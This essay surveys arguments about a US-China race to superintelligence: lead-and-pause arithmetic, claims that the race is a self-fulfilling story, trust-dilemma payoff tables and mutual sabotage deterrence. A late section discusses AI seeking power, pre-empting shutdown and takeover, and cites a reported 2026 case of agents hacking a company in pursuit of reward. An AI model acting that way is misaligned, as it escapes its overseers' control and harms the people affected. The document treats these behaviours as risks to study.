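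Trump sounded more flexible in a CBS interview broadcast in November, after his party lost the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, but he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position". He added that China had no guardrails. This is wrong, since China makes companies register public chatbots with its regulators, although those rules mostly concern political content. Eleven days later, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He also said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

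Trump therefore seems open to some domestic rules but not to an international regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) reports that he put China "one year behind us" in the CBS interview. If he believes that figure, he could accept a safety rule that delayed American companies by six months, and they would still be well ahead. He also said the risk was much less real than people claim, which may be why he doesn't draw that conclusion.

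### What a lead can buy

Suppose the leading country pauses development for testing while its rival continues at the same speed. Each month of testing then shortens the lead by a month. If the leader wants to be at least two months ahead when it resumes, in case it has misjudged its rival, a 12-month lead allows ten months of testing and a 4-month lead allows two.

Aschenbrenner suggests that a country might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. The last column shows where the country would stand after such a pause.

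| Lead at the start | Testing it can pay for, keeping two months in reserve | Position after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 22 months | 18 months ahead |
| 12 months | 10 months | 6 months ahead |
| 7 months | 5 months | 1 month ahead |
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months behind |

Trump's estimate corresponds to the 12-month row. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, and at times by as little as four. With a seven-month lead, the United States could pause once for six months and barely stay ahead. Aschenbrenner gives two years as an example of a healthy lead and says that a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety. By that standard, the United States does not have the lead that his strategy requires.

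A government could also lose its lead by overestimating it. If it believed it was 12 months ahead, it might spend ten months on testing, and it would finish three months behind if its actual lead was seven months.

A country that uses two months of its lead on one system also has two months less for the next, unless it pulls ahead again. Testing uses less of the lead if engineers keep developing the next model while others examine the finished one. But this doesn't help much if the danger comes from development itself, and Aschenbrenner expects to need the pause during development.

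### Whether a leader would spend its lead

Even a 4-month lead would leave time for more testing than companies usually do. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage reports that in 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Testing has become more efficient, but Brundage thinks competition explains part of the change.

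China can't be the whole reason the companies didn't wait, because they weren't using even the time that their lead over China gave them. An American company that waits two months may stay ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still lose customers to another American company, so no single company can decide to use the country's lead.

Aschenbrenner's answer in *Situational Awareness* (2024) is for the government to take charge. He expects Washington to bring the leading American researchers into a single national project, which could pause without losing to a domestic competitor. A law that applied to every American company would have much the same effect and be easier to reverse. Proponents can also say, correctly, that a leader at least has the choice of slowing down, but a government that raced because it feared coming second would still have that fear when the time came to pause.

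Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026) reports a scholar's argument that slowing American AI would slow China's as well. If Chinese laboratories learn much of what they know from American ones, the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing. But Chinese laboratories could keep copying existing American work until they caught up. The argument therefore supports the claim that China would struggle to overtake the United States during a pause much more strongly than the claim that the American lead would survive one.

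### Whether theft erases the lead

Aschenbrenner himself raised this problem in 2024, writing that China could easily break into American laboratories and that someone could explain the most important research ideas in a one-hour call. If a spy copied a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces, China would not even have to train the model itself. A 12-month lead in the table could then disappear overnight. If that happened halfway through a ten-month pause, the rival would have the remaining five months to pull ahead.

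American officials warn that Chinese laboratories are already stealing intellectual property from American ones and quickly closing the gap, according to Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands*. The officials have an interest in blaming theft for the narrowing gap, since their administration promoted chip exports a year earlier.

Proponents reply that laboratories should be much more secure, with their most valuable models on isolated computers and stricter checks on staff. They can also point out that a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Brundage, who opposes an unrestrained race, agrees that computing power would be the main limit on other states. Both replies are good, but the United States has only partly adopted the policy they describe. If it races before securing its laboratories, it may also be funding the development of China's AI.

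### Whether racing provokes the rival

A country that announces it is seeking a decisive advantage gives its rival a reason to hurry. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an online essay, argues that Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by portraying the competition as a struggle for national survival. Aschenbrenner accepts part of the danger, since he expects strong incentives to strike first, including by attacking a rival's data centres before it can gain a permanent lead.

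He replies that a close race would be more dangerous than a clear victory, and that his offer would give China a better option than a desperate last attempt to stop the United States. The timing of the offer is a weakness, because the United States would make it when its victory was certain but not yet complete, which is when China would have the most to gain from sabotage. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it. Jervis's point about successors applies especially strongly here, because a future president would inherit the power without having made the promise.

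Amodei's offer is easier to believe because countries could start receiving benefits before anyone had won. But his coalition would also seek military superiority, and Beijing would have to decide whether to take that aim or the offer of benefits more seriously.

### Who would control the winner

The tools that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands would also be available to an elected president. A robot police force that never refuses an order removes a check on power in any country. Aschenbrenner still argues that the government is a better owner than a company, because officials answer to Congress and the courts and a chief executive does not. He prefers democracy because, he says, he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can find and correct its mistakes.

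In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He would rule out mass surveillance of a country's own citizens, for example.

Events in 2026 give some support to both the worry and the answer. Trump told CBS that the Justice Department had warned the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail", without naming the person or the offence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports that his administration also barred Anthropic from government work as a security risk, and that a federal judge later ruled this illegal. The courts restrained the president, but only after he had acted. A leader with a decisive advantage might not need to wait for the courts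 or obey them.

All of this assumes that somebody controls the winning system. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that Amodei's strategy is against American interests whatever one thinks of China, largely because he doubts that anybody would control it.

### Kreps's case for speed

Sarah Kreps argues for moving fast to shorten the uncertain period before AGI, a reason that doesn't depend on either country winning. She compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

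She also thinks that AGI could help governments understand one another. Before ordering a blockade, for example, leaders could use it to run simulations that estimate the economic damage and the chance that the conflict would spread. Countries would build their own systems but could agree on common ways to test them and present the results. Even if their aims still conflicted, they might reach similar forecasts of a move's consequences.

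Kreps assumes that rivals can roughly judge each other's progress from published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She admits that a state could suffer if it opened up while its rival stayed secret. Her argument is hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's, because the secrecy that protects a lead from theft also hides it from rivals.

She also expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so speed could save many years of uncertainty. In the same collection, Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, hurrying could shorten the wait only a little and would mostly reduce the time for testing.

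The Cold War example also partly undercuts her argument. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, before the Korean War and 13 years before the Cuban missile crisis, so the arrival of the weapon did not end the uncertainty. Satellites, a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and arms control talks later reduced it, and governments had to choose to set up the last two.

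## The view that the race is largely a story that could make itself true

Some scholars accept that the United States and China compete over AI but doubt that both are racing for world dominance. They think Americans, many of them in the technology industry, have described a race that China had not entered. They fear that governments will make this description true by acting on it.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the dangers of talking about a race as well as those of an actual race, such as less care over safety and a higher risk of conflict. A government that wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it has the same reason to skip a safety test as one that is right. The paper did not claim that the talk was baseless. Laboratories were already competing for a small number of skilled researchers, and China had announced that it aimed to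 lead the world in AI.

Whether the race is real or only a story affects how it can be stopped. Better information can correct a false belief about a rival, but a real race ends only if the rivals reach an agreement or one of them gives up. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethical guidelines for AI, cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and argues that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". It expresses the hope that people can turn the race into global cooperation if they stop thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups. That change in thinking could weaken a narrative, but it would do much less to stop a rival that really was trying to win.

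### Scharre's test for an arms race

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies a definition of an arms race that Michael Wallace published in 1979. Under that definition, military spending in two or more countries must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25 per cent.

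Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies invested far more, but mostly not in weapons. Scharre compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which made countries stronger mainly by making their economies more productive.

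A small share of the budget can still grow quickly. Transformer, which counts AI funding more narrowly than Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year. That is faster than the rates Wallace associated with arms races, but Wallace was measuring total military spending, and an extra $1 billion hardly changes a budget of $700 billion. Scharre was right by Wallace's definition, though that definition would miss a dangerous contest in software that cost the armed forces very little.

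Scharre thought that military AI was still dangerous because the United States and China faced a security dilemma, in which both could end up worse off without spending much more. In the First World War, for example, Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage. With AI, he feared that each side would automate more decisions to match the other's speed, until people could no longer control how a war escalated or end it.

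He also feared that armed forces would put AI into service before they had finished testing it. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. To meet a funding deadline, its managers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The managers had no foreign rival to beat, but the case shows that armed forces will skip tests when they feel short of time, and a belief in a race would give them another reason to feel that way. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Scharre is vice president, had already warned that the "AI arms race" narrative was itself creating significant new risks.

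Scharre held to this position in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025. AI still accounted for only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, and he thought the real contest was over which armed forces could learn to use it well. He said that in most military revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology had mattered more than getting it first. But he also described an "arms race in speed", which he compared to high-frequency trading, where algorithms have set off sudden market crashes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody has the same power to pause a war. Scharre expected fighting to take several decades to reach that speed.

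### Who tells the story

Scharre was writing about weapons, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", is about the broader claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world. He concludes that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. His claim is narrower than his title suggests, because it is compatible with real competition over chips, markets and military uses of AI.

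*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes another version of the argument, in which a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues followed the chapter with "When the Chips Are Down", a paper on how technology companies and investors have used the story in Washington. The examples below come from a Transformer article by one of the co-authors, which sets out much of the same evidence and so does not independently confirm the paper.

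| Who | What they said | What they wanted or stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials in 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate in 2018 | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, to a House subcommittee | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | Military contracts, including one worth $249 million in 2022 |
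| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |

Altman's case is the most damaging, because one of the officials concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's later comments on the Trump administration's action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. The other examples show that speakers stood to gain from what they said, which is weaker evidence that they said anything false.

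Companies also spread the story through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and political campaigns. Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the president that America had to win "the AI War". Meta funded an advocacy group that ran television advertisements with a similar message. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political committee that has raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that treating economic and security goals as parts of one arms race is "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them support from the US government and perhaps from other governments.

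Commercial interest explains less about the Biden administration, which introduced the chip controls of October 2022. Several people who worked on those controls had connections to research institutes concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation with the same concern, had funded some of the institutes. These people seem to have believed that AGI could arrive suddenly and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage, and they were not selling AI to the Pentagon. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

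The last two rows of the table show that the same story can support opposite policies. Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want America to win, but Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China and Nvidia wants to sell them there. The story therefore gives a government little help in choosing between the two policies. People mainly use it to win attention and money for whatever they already wanted. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, called this an "open secret" in the city: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

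### How a false claim could become true

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that is false at first but makes people behave in ways that make it true. In his example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. They all withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a similar process in AI. American companies tell the US government that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else, and that China must not be first. Chinese leaders hear this too. The US then restricts China's access to advanced chips. Chinese leaders, who now have reason to fear permanent inferiority, restrict exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, and put more money into their own chip industry. Americans point to these measures as proof that China was racing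 all along, and call for tighter controls.

This process depends on what the two governments want. In the trust dilemma set out earlier, restraint is the better choice only while a state thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back. If lobbying lowers Washington's estimate of that chance from 60 to 40 per cent, racing becomes the better choice. Beijing sees Washington racing and lowers its own estimate, and its response makes Washington's new estimate look correct. If the AI race is instead a prisoner's dilemma, both sides will race whatever they expect of each other, so the story makes no difference and it matters little who started it.

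The dates only partly fit Werner's account. American fears of losing a race took hold in 2017 after China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the first move was not purely American. The $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024 was its third round of state investment in chips in ten years, and the first two came before the controls of October 2022. China already wanted its own chip industry, although the controls made the need much more urgent. More money for chips also doesn't show that China is trying to build superintelligence first.

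More direct evidence comes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which Sacks was attending when the White House published its action plan. The plan's opening line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it describes how talk of a race would have to make itself true inside a rival country, by weakening those who favour restraint.

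Werner shares Ferguson's fear that a frightened China might move against Taiwan. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" of American controls and Chinese responses that could lead to such a move. This could happen even if China had never wanted a race to superintelligence.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have acted on exaggerated fears of a rival's technology before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942, as the American project grew much larger, German officials decided a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and kept their own research small.

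By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but the project went on, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union, whose spies had followed the work, then hurried to build its own. Germany never built a bomb, but the belief that it might do so led to the weapon over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed for decades.

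The missile gap fits the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy better. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of these missiles by the early 1960s. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles America built in response, gave the highest figures. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

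By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped to show that the Soviet Union had at most a couple of dozen long-range missiles, and the true number was probably about four. The United States was far ahead. Kennedy's government nevertheless continued a build-up that produced 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in October it publicly described the size of the American advantage. A year later Khrushchev placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for having so few long-range ones. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built long-range missiles very quickly, and by about 1970 it had more than the United States.

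The claim of 1960 had therefore come true ten years late, partly because of the American build-up. Soviet leaders also wanted equal status with the United States, and their generals wanted more missiles. Nobody knows how many missiles the Soviets would have built if the United States had stopped its build-up in 1961.

In both cases, officials had good reason to take the threat seriously at first. Their mistake was to carry on much as before after better information had removed that reason. The United States could have waited about a year for fairly good satellite evidence on the missile gap before deciding how many missiles to build.

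### If the claim is true anyway

A rival might have a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, say only that China is not obviously trying to reach ASI first "at any rate in public". Outsiders could not have learned of the Manhattan Project from published plans. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that it existed after noticing that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on fission.

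A secret programme to build superintelligence would be harder to hide from intelligence agencies than from the public, since current methods need huge numbers of advanced chips. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to pool its computing power, which makes a large secret programme less likely without ruling it out. Even a small chance of such a programme would justify funding a search for one and improving security at American laboratories, but it would not justify telling Congress that China is known to be racing.

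Companies can also profit from a claim that is true, as a vaccine manufacturer does when it warns of a real epidemic. Werner herself believes that AI is too powerful for the United States to let a rival gain the advantage, though she thinks the companies' rhetoric makes that danger worse. China also benefits from appearing uninterested in winning a race, because Washington might relax its chip controls if it stopped believing in one. The evidence about who profits is therefore a reason to check both the companies' claims about China and China's claims about itself.

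The story isn't exclusively American, either. In 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and CNAS wrote two years later that this view had become commonplace in world capitals. Putin's remark weakens the suggestion that Silicon Valley invented the story, though it doesn't show that China shares the view.

The hardest objection for Ó hÉigeartaigh to answer is that the race may once have been a fiction but may now be real. Scholars and former officials still dispute the framing. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) includes a former Japanese foreign minister among its contributors, and *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, calls it "the race that isn't one". But an American president now says that whoever wins AI wins. That statement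 alone makes it more reasonable for Chinese leaders to prepare for a race, whatever they believed when companies began warning about China.

Werner wrote in 2024 that companies might reasonably raise the alarm if China were moving as fast as it could while Washington lagged behind. She judged that China was then about a year behind the leading American models. Two years later, China's pace is debatable, but Washington is plainly not lagging, so more alarm from American companies would add to the fear without correcting any American neglect.

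Even if the two countries are now racing, it matters whether fear started the race, because reassurance may work on a frightened rival but probably not on an ambitious one. Werner proposes sharing some of the benefits, for example by giving other countries access to the most capable models on secure hardware, so that they have less reason to fear being left behind. If the United States controlled that access, a later president could withdraw it, which is also the weakness of Aschenbrenner's offer.

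## The view that a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Aschenbrenner and the critics discussed so far disagree largely about facts, such as how close China is and whether it is trying to win. Other writers accept most of his factual claims but argue that his conclusion doesn't follow from them, because the power that would make the technology worth racing for would also make the race too dangerous.

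Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They call it an internal critique because it adopts the premises of the case for racing without claiming they are true. They published it a month after the US-China Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### What a government must believe in order to race

One premise is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this could happen only if AI made a sudden leap. If AI strengthened armies gradually, rivals could build their own systems and keep up, or notice the threat and interfere. ASI would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities still has a means of defence.

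The other premise is that governments put survival first and understand what ASI could do. A government that did not understand this would have no reason to hurry.

Most AI policy depends on neither premise, since a country can pay for chips, factories and military software to gain a general technological advantage. Katzke and Futerman criticise a narrower policy, a state project to reach ASI before anyone else, and don't object to seeking a general advantage.

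### War, loss of control and power at home

If the United States began such a project, China would have reason to fear for its nuclear deterrent and therefore its survival. It would have to act before the project succeeded. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons, might seem less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players in a war game don't face real losses, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do.

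Better security would not remove the danger. If China could steal the project's research, it would keep pace and the United States would gain little by racing. If security prevented the theft, China would have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see only three cases in which their argument would fail, and they reject all three. The first is that China has not realised what ASI means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The second is that the United States hides the project, which would be hard because of the buildings, electricity and supply chains a project of that size needs. The third is that China expects to win, which it would do only if the race were very close, and then the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

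The paper's answer about a China unaware of the importance of superintelligence is its least convincing. A government might expect its rival to recognize that importance in two years and want to be far ahead by then. Racing would then make sense, although a huge national project would probably alert the rival sooner.

They argue that if the premise of a decisive advantage is true, loss of control is both more harmful and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A sudden leap in ability would also leave researchers little time to test whether methods that controlled a weaker system still worked on a much stronger one, and governments in a race would be tempted to move people and computing power away from that work.

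Even a system that stayed under control would raise the problem of who could check the winning government at home. Developers would have to build an ASI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can. Deciding which orders it should refuse would take a public debate, and a secret crash programme leaves no time for one. Katzke and Futerman would prefer a world led by the United States to one led by China or Russia if the United States remained a democracy, but they fear that winning could end its democracy.

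A country would have to avoid all three dangers to win anything worth having. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of avoiding each one, it would have only about a 51 per cent chance of avoiding them all.

### Why they call it a trust dilemma

These dangers do not show that a state should hold back, because its rival may race anyway. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is 90 per cent sure that it could control an ASI. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers a Chinese victory at least as bad as losing control. Building then carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 20 per cent for holding back. A government that cares only about national survival will build, even though doing so also risks everyone else's survival.

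But an agreement that reduced the 20 per cent to 5 per cent would make holding back the safer choice, even though China might still cheat. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The lone racer gets only 2 because it still faces war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. The payoffs form the stag hunt described earlier. With these illustrative numbers, restraint is the better choice whenever the rival's chance of holding back is above one in nine.

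The threshold is that low partly because they treat being left behind as only slightly worse than a race between the two states, even though their own premise is that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If the payoff for being left behind is −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises from 11 to 58 per cent. They could answer that a race between two states also ends with one at the other's mercy, or with both destroyed, so its payoff should fall too. If both payoffs are −10, restraint is the better choice as long as there is any chance that the other state will also hold back. How much trust a government needs therefore depends on how much worse being left behind would be than racing.

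### How Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the game

A year later, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) arrived at the same game in *Against racing to AGI*. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and change one payoff at a time, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. They write about AGI, but their argument applies to any AI that might give a state a decisive advantage. In the table, each number is a state's own payoff.

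| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the final row, a state most prefers that neither state races, then that it races alone, then that both race, and last that it holds back alone. According to the paper, only the order of these preferences matters, so a government cannot use the table to work out how sure it must be that its rival will hold back.

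A catastrophe here means the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. AI might take over, or the people who control it might misuse it. A rival might start a preventive war. Repeated disruption might wear societies down until they collapse, or competition might lead people to hand over one decision after another to machines. Research on making AI do what its developers intend would directly prevent only the takeover. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which governments can create only so fast.

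Racing would also make the technical research harder. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaced it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model would lose much of their value, because a government that felt unable to stop could do little in response.

These arguments are strong, but in the table they only lower the payoff for a two-sided race from 2 to 1, so each state still does better by racing whatever the other does. According to a footnote in the paper, however, extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If the payoff fell far enough to make a two-sided race worse than being left behind, the second row would become Chicken, and in the last row a state would do best to hold back whatever its rival did.

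A state also has less reason to race alone if a lead is unlikely to let it dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that dominance might require being many generations of AI ahead, and that rivals could prevent such a lead. Rivals could steal the leader's technology, since observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means keeping out the most capable state hackers. They could also sabotage the leader. A sudden intelligence explosion might leave rivals too little time to respond, but it would increase the chance that nobody controlled the winning system.

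For these reasons they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance. In the third row, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race.

The trust dilemma therefore depends on the last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The paper argues that states which held back could share safety research, agree on tests and lower the risk of war, but it leaves open how likely such cooperation is. If Washington and Beijing slowed down but stayed as hostile as before, 5 would be too high.

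The tables also treat the rival's choice as given, which leaves out the danger that racing provokes a rival to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race no matter what, because they think no government could be certain of that.

### When the AI wins the race

In October 2026 both philosophers and the international relations scholar Matthew Rendall restated the argument for his field, where most writing on AI has been about systems limited to particular tasks. They say a race to ASI would carry two risks familiar from earlier arms races, losing the race and starting a war. They add a new risk, that AI itself might take the dominant position that realists expect a winning state to occupy.

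They expect AI to seek power for a reason similar to Mearsheimer's for expecting states to do so. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually have a better chance if it survives and controls more resources. A system that expected people to switch it off would have a reason to act first, and people who suspected this would have a reason to switch it off early. This would create a security dilemma between people and machines, in which either might strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

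The resemblance is not conclusive, because developers choose how to train and test AI, whereas nobody designs a rival state. Rendall and colleagues accept that the danger is uncertain. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none. They also cite cases of AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of a reward, including a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These cases are good evidence that current training does not make AI reliably obedient, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to take over.

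Even hostile governments share an interest in preventing loss of control, because no state would gain if its rival lost control of an ASI. Rendall and colleagues therefore think a state should give away good safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This kind of help doesn't require a treaty or much trust. But a method for making AI follow orders could also make a rival's military AI more useful.

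Shared methods would not help if somebody ignored them. When several developers each decide whether a system is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 per cent.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

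The deterrence proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues would prevent a race through fear rather than trust. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would threaten its rivals because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and if it lost control, the system might destroy them along with the state itself.

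Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. A government that expected this would not attempt the project. In terms of the table, the threat greatly reduces the payoff for racing alone, because the lone racer would probably never finish.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position. It would keep them from racing only if each could see roughly what the other was doing, knew what would provoke an attack, and believed that the attack would happen and would work.

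Satellites can photograph a rival's data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or running a chatbot. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in a 2025 critique that mutual sabotage probably won't work, regard this poor visibility as an important difference from nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it could cause a war if a state that suspected its rival of hiding its most advanced work fired missiles at the wrong data centre. They also expect better chips and training methods to reduce the need for huge data centres, so that sabotage could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently.

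It is also unclear what would provoke an attack, because AI improves in many small steps, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, has examined how MAIM would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. He especially wants states to set the limit early enough to leave time to act. The drawback of an early limit is that bombing a data centre to stop work that still looks ordinary would seem grossly disproportionate.

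This affects whether anyone would believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues cite Wildeford and Delaney to support their doubts, described earlier, about a war over AI. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The threat could therefore be credible at the last moment but not earlier, when there would be more time to negotiate.

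Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the scheme's stability in a 2025 commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*. One problem is that sabotage may not work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely caused severe damage to chosen targets, even in wars involving states skilled at them. A leading AI project could also use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, states could threaten only missile strikes.

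MAIM also works only while data centres remain vulnerable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that a state could discourage attacks on its AI projects by protecting its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals by being more open or sharing technology. Protection and retaliation are ordinary defensive policies, but both would undermine a system that relies on each side being able to sabotage the other. Jervis described the same problem with missile defences. If the United States fully secured its laboratories against theft, as Aschenbrenner recommends, it would also weaken this form of deterrence.

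Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, that states would threaten sabotage in any case, and that the right measures could make those threats more stabilising. This is a good answer to the objection that MAIM would introduce a new danger, but a poor one to the objection that the sabotage would fail. Mueller also questions the premise that no superpower would stand by, because China might be content to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then copy them.

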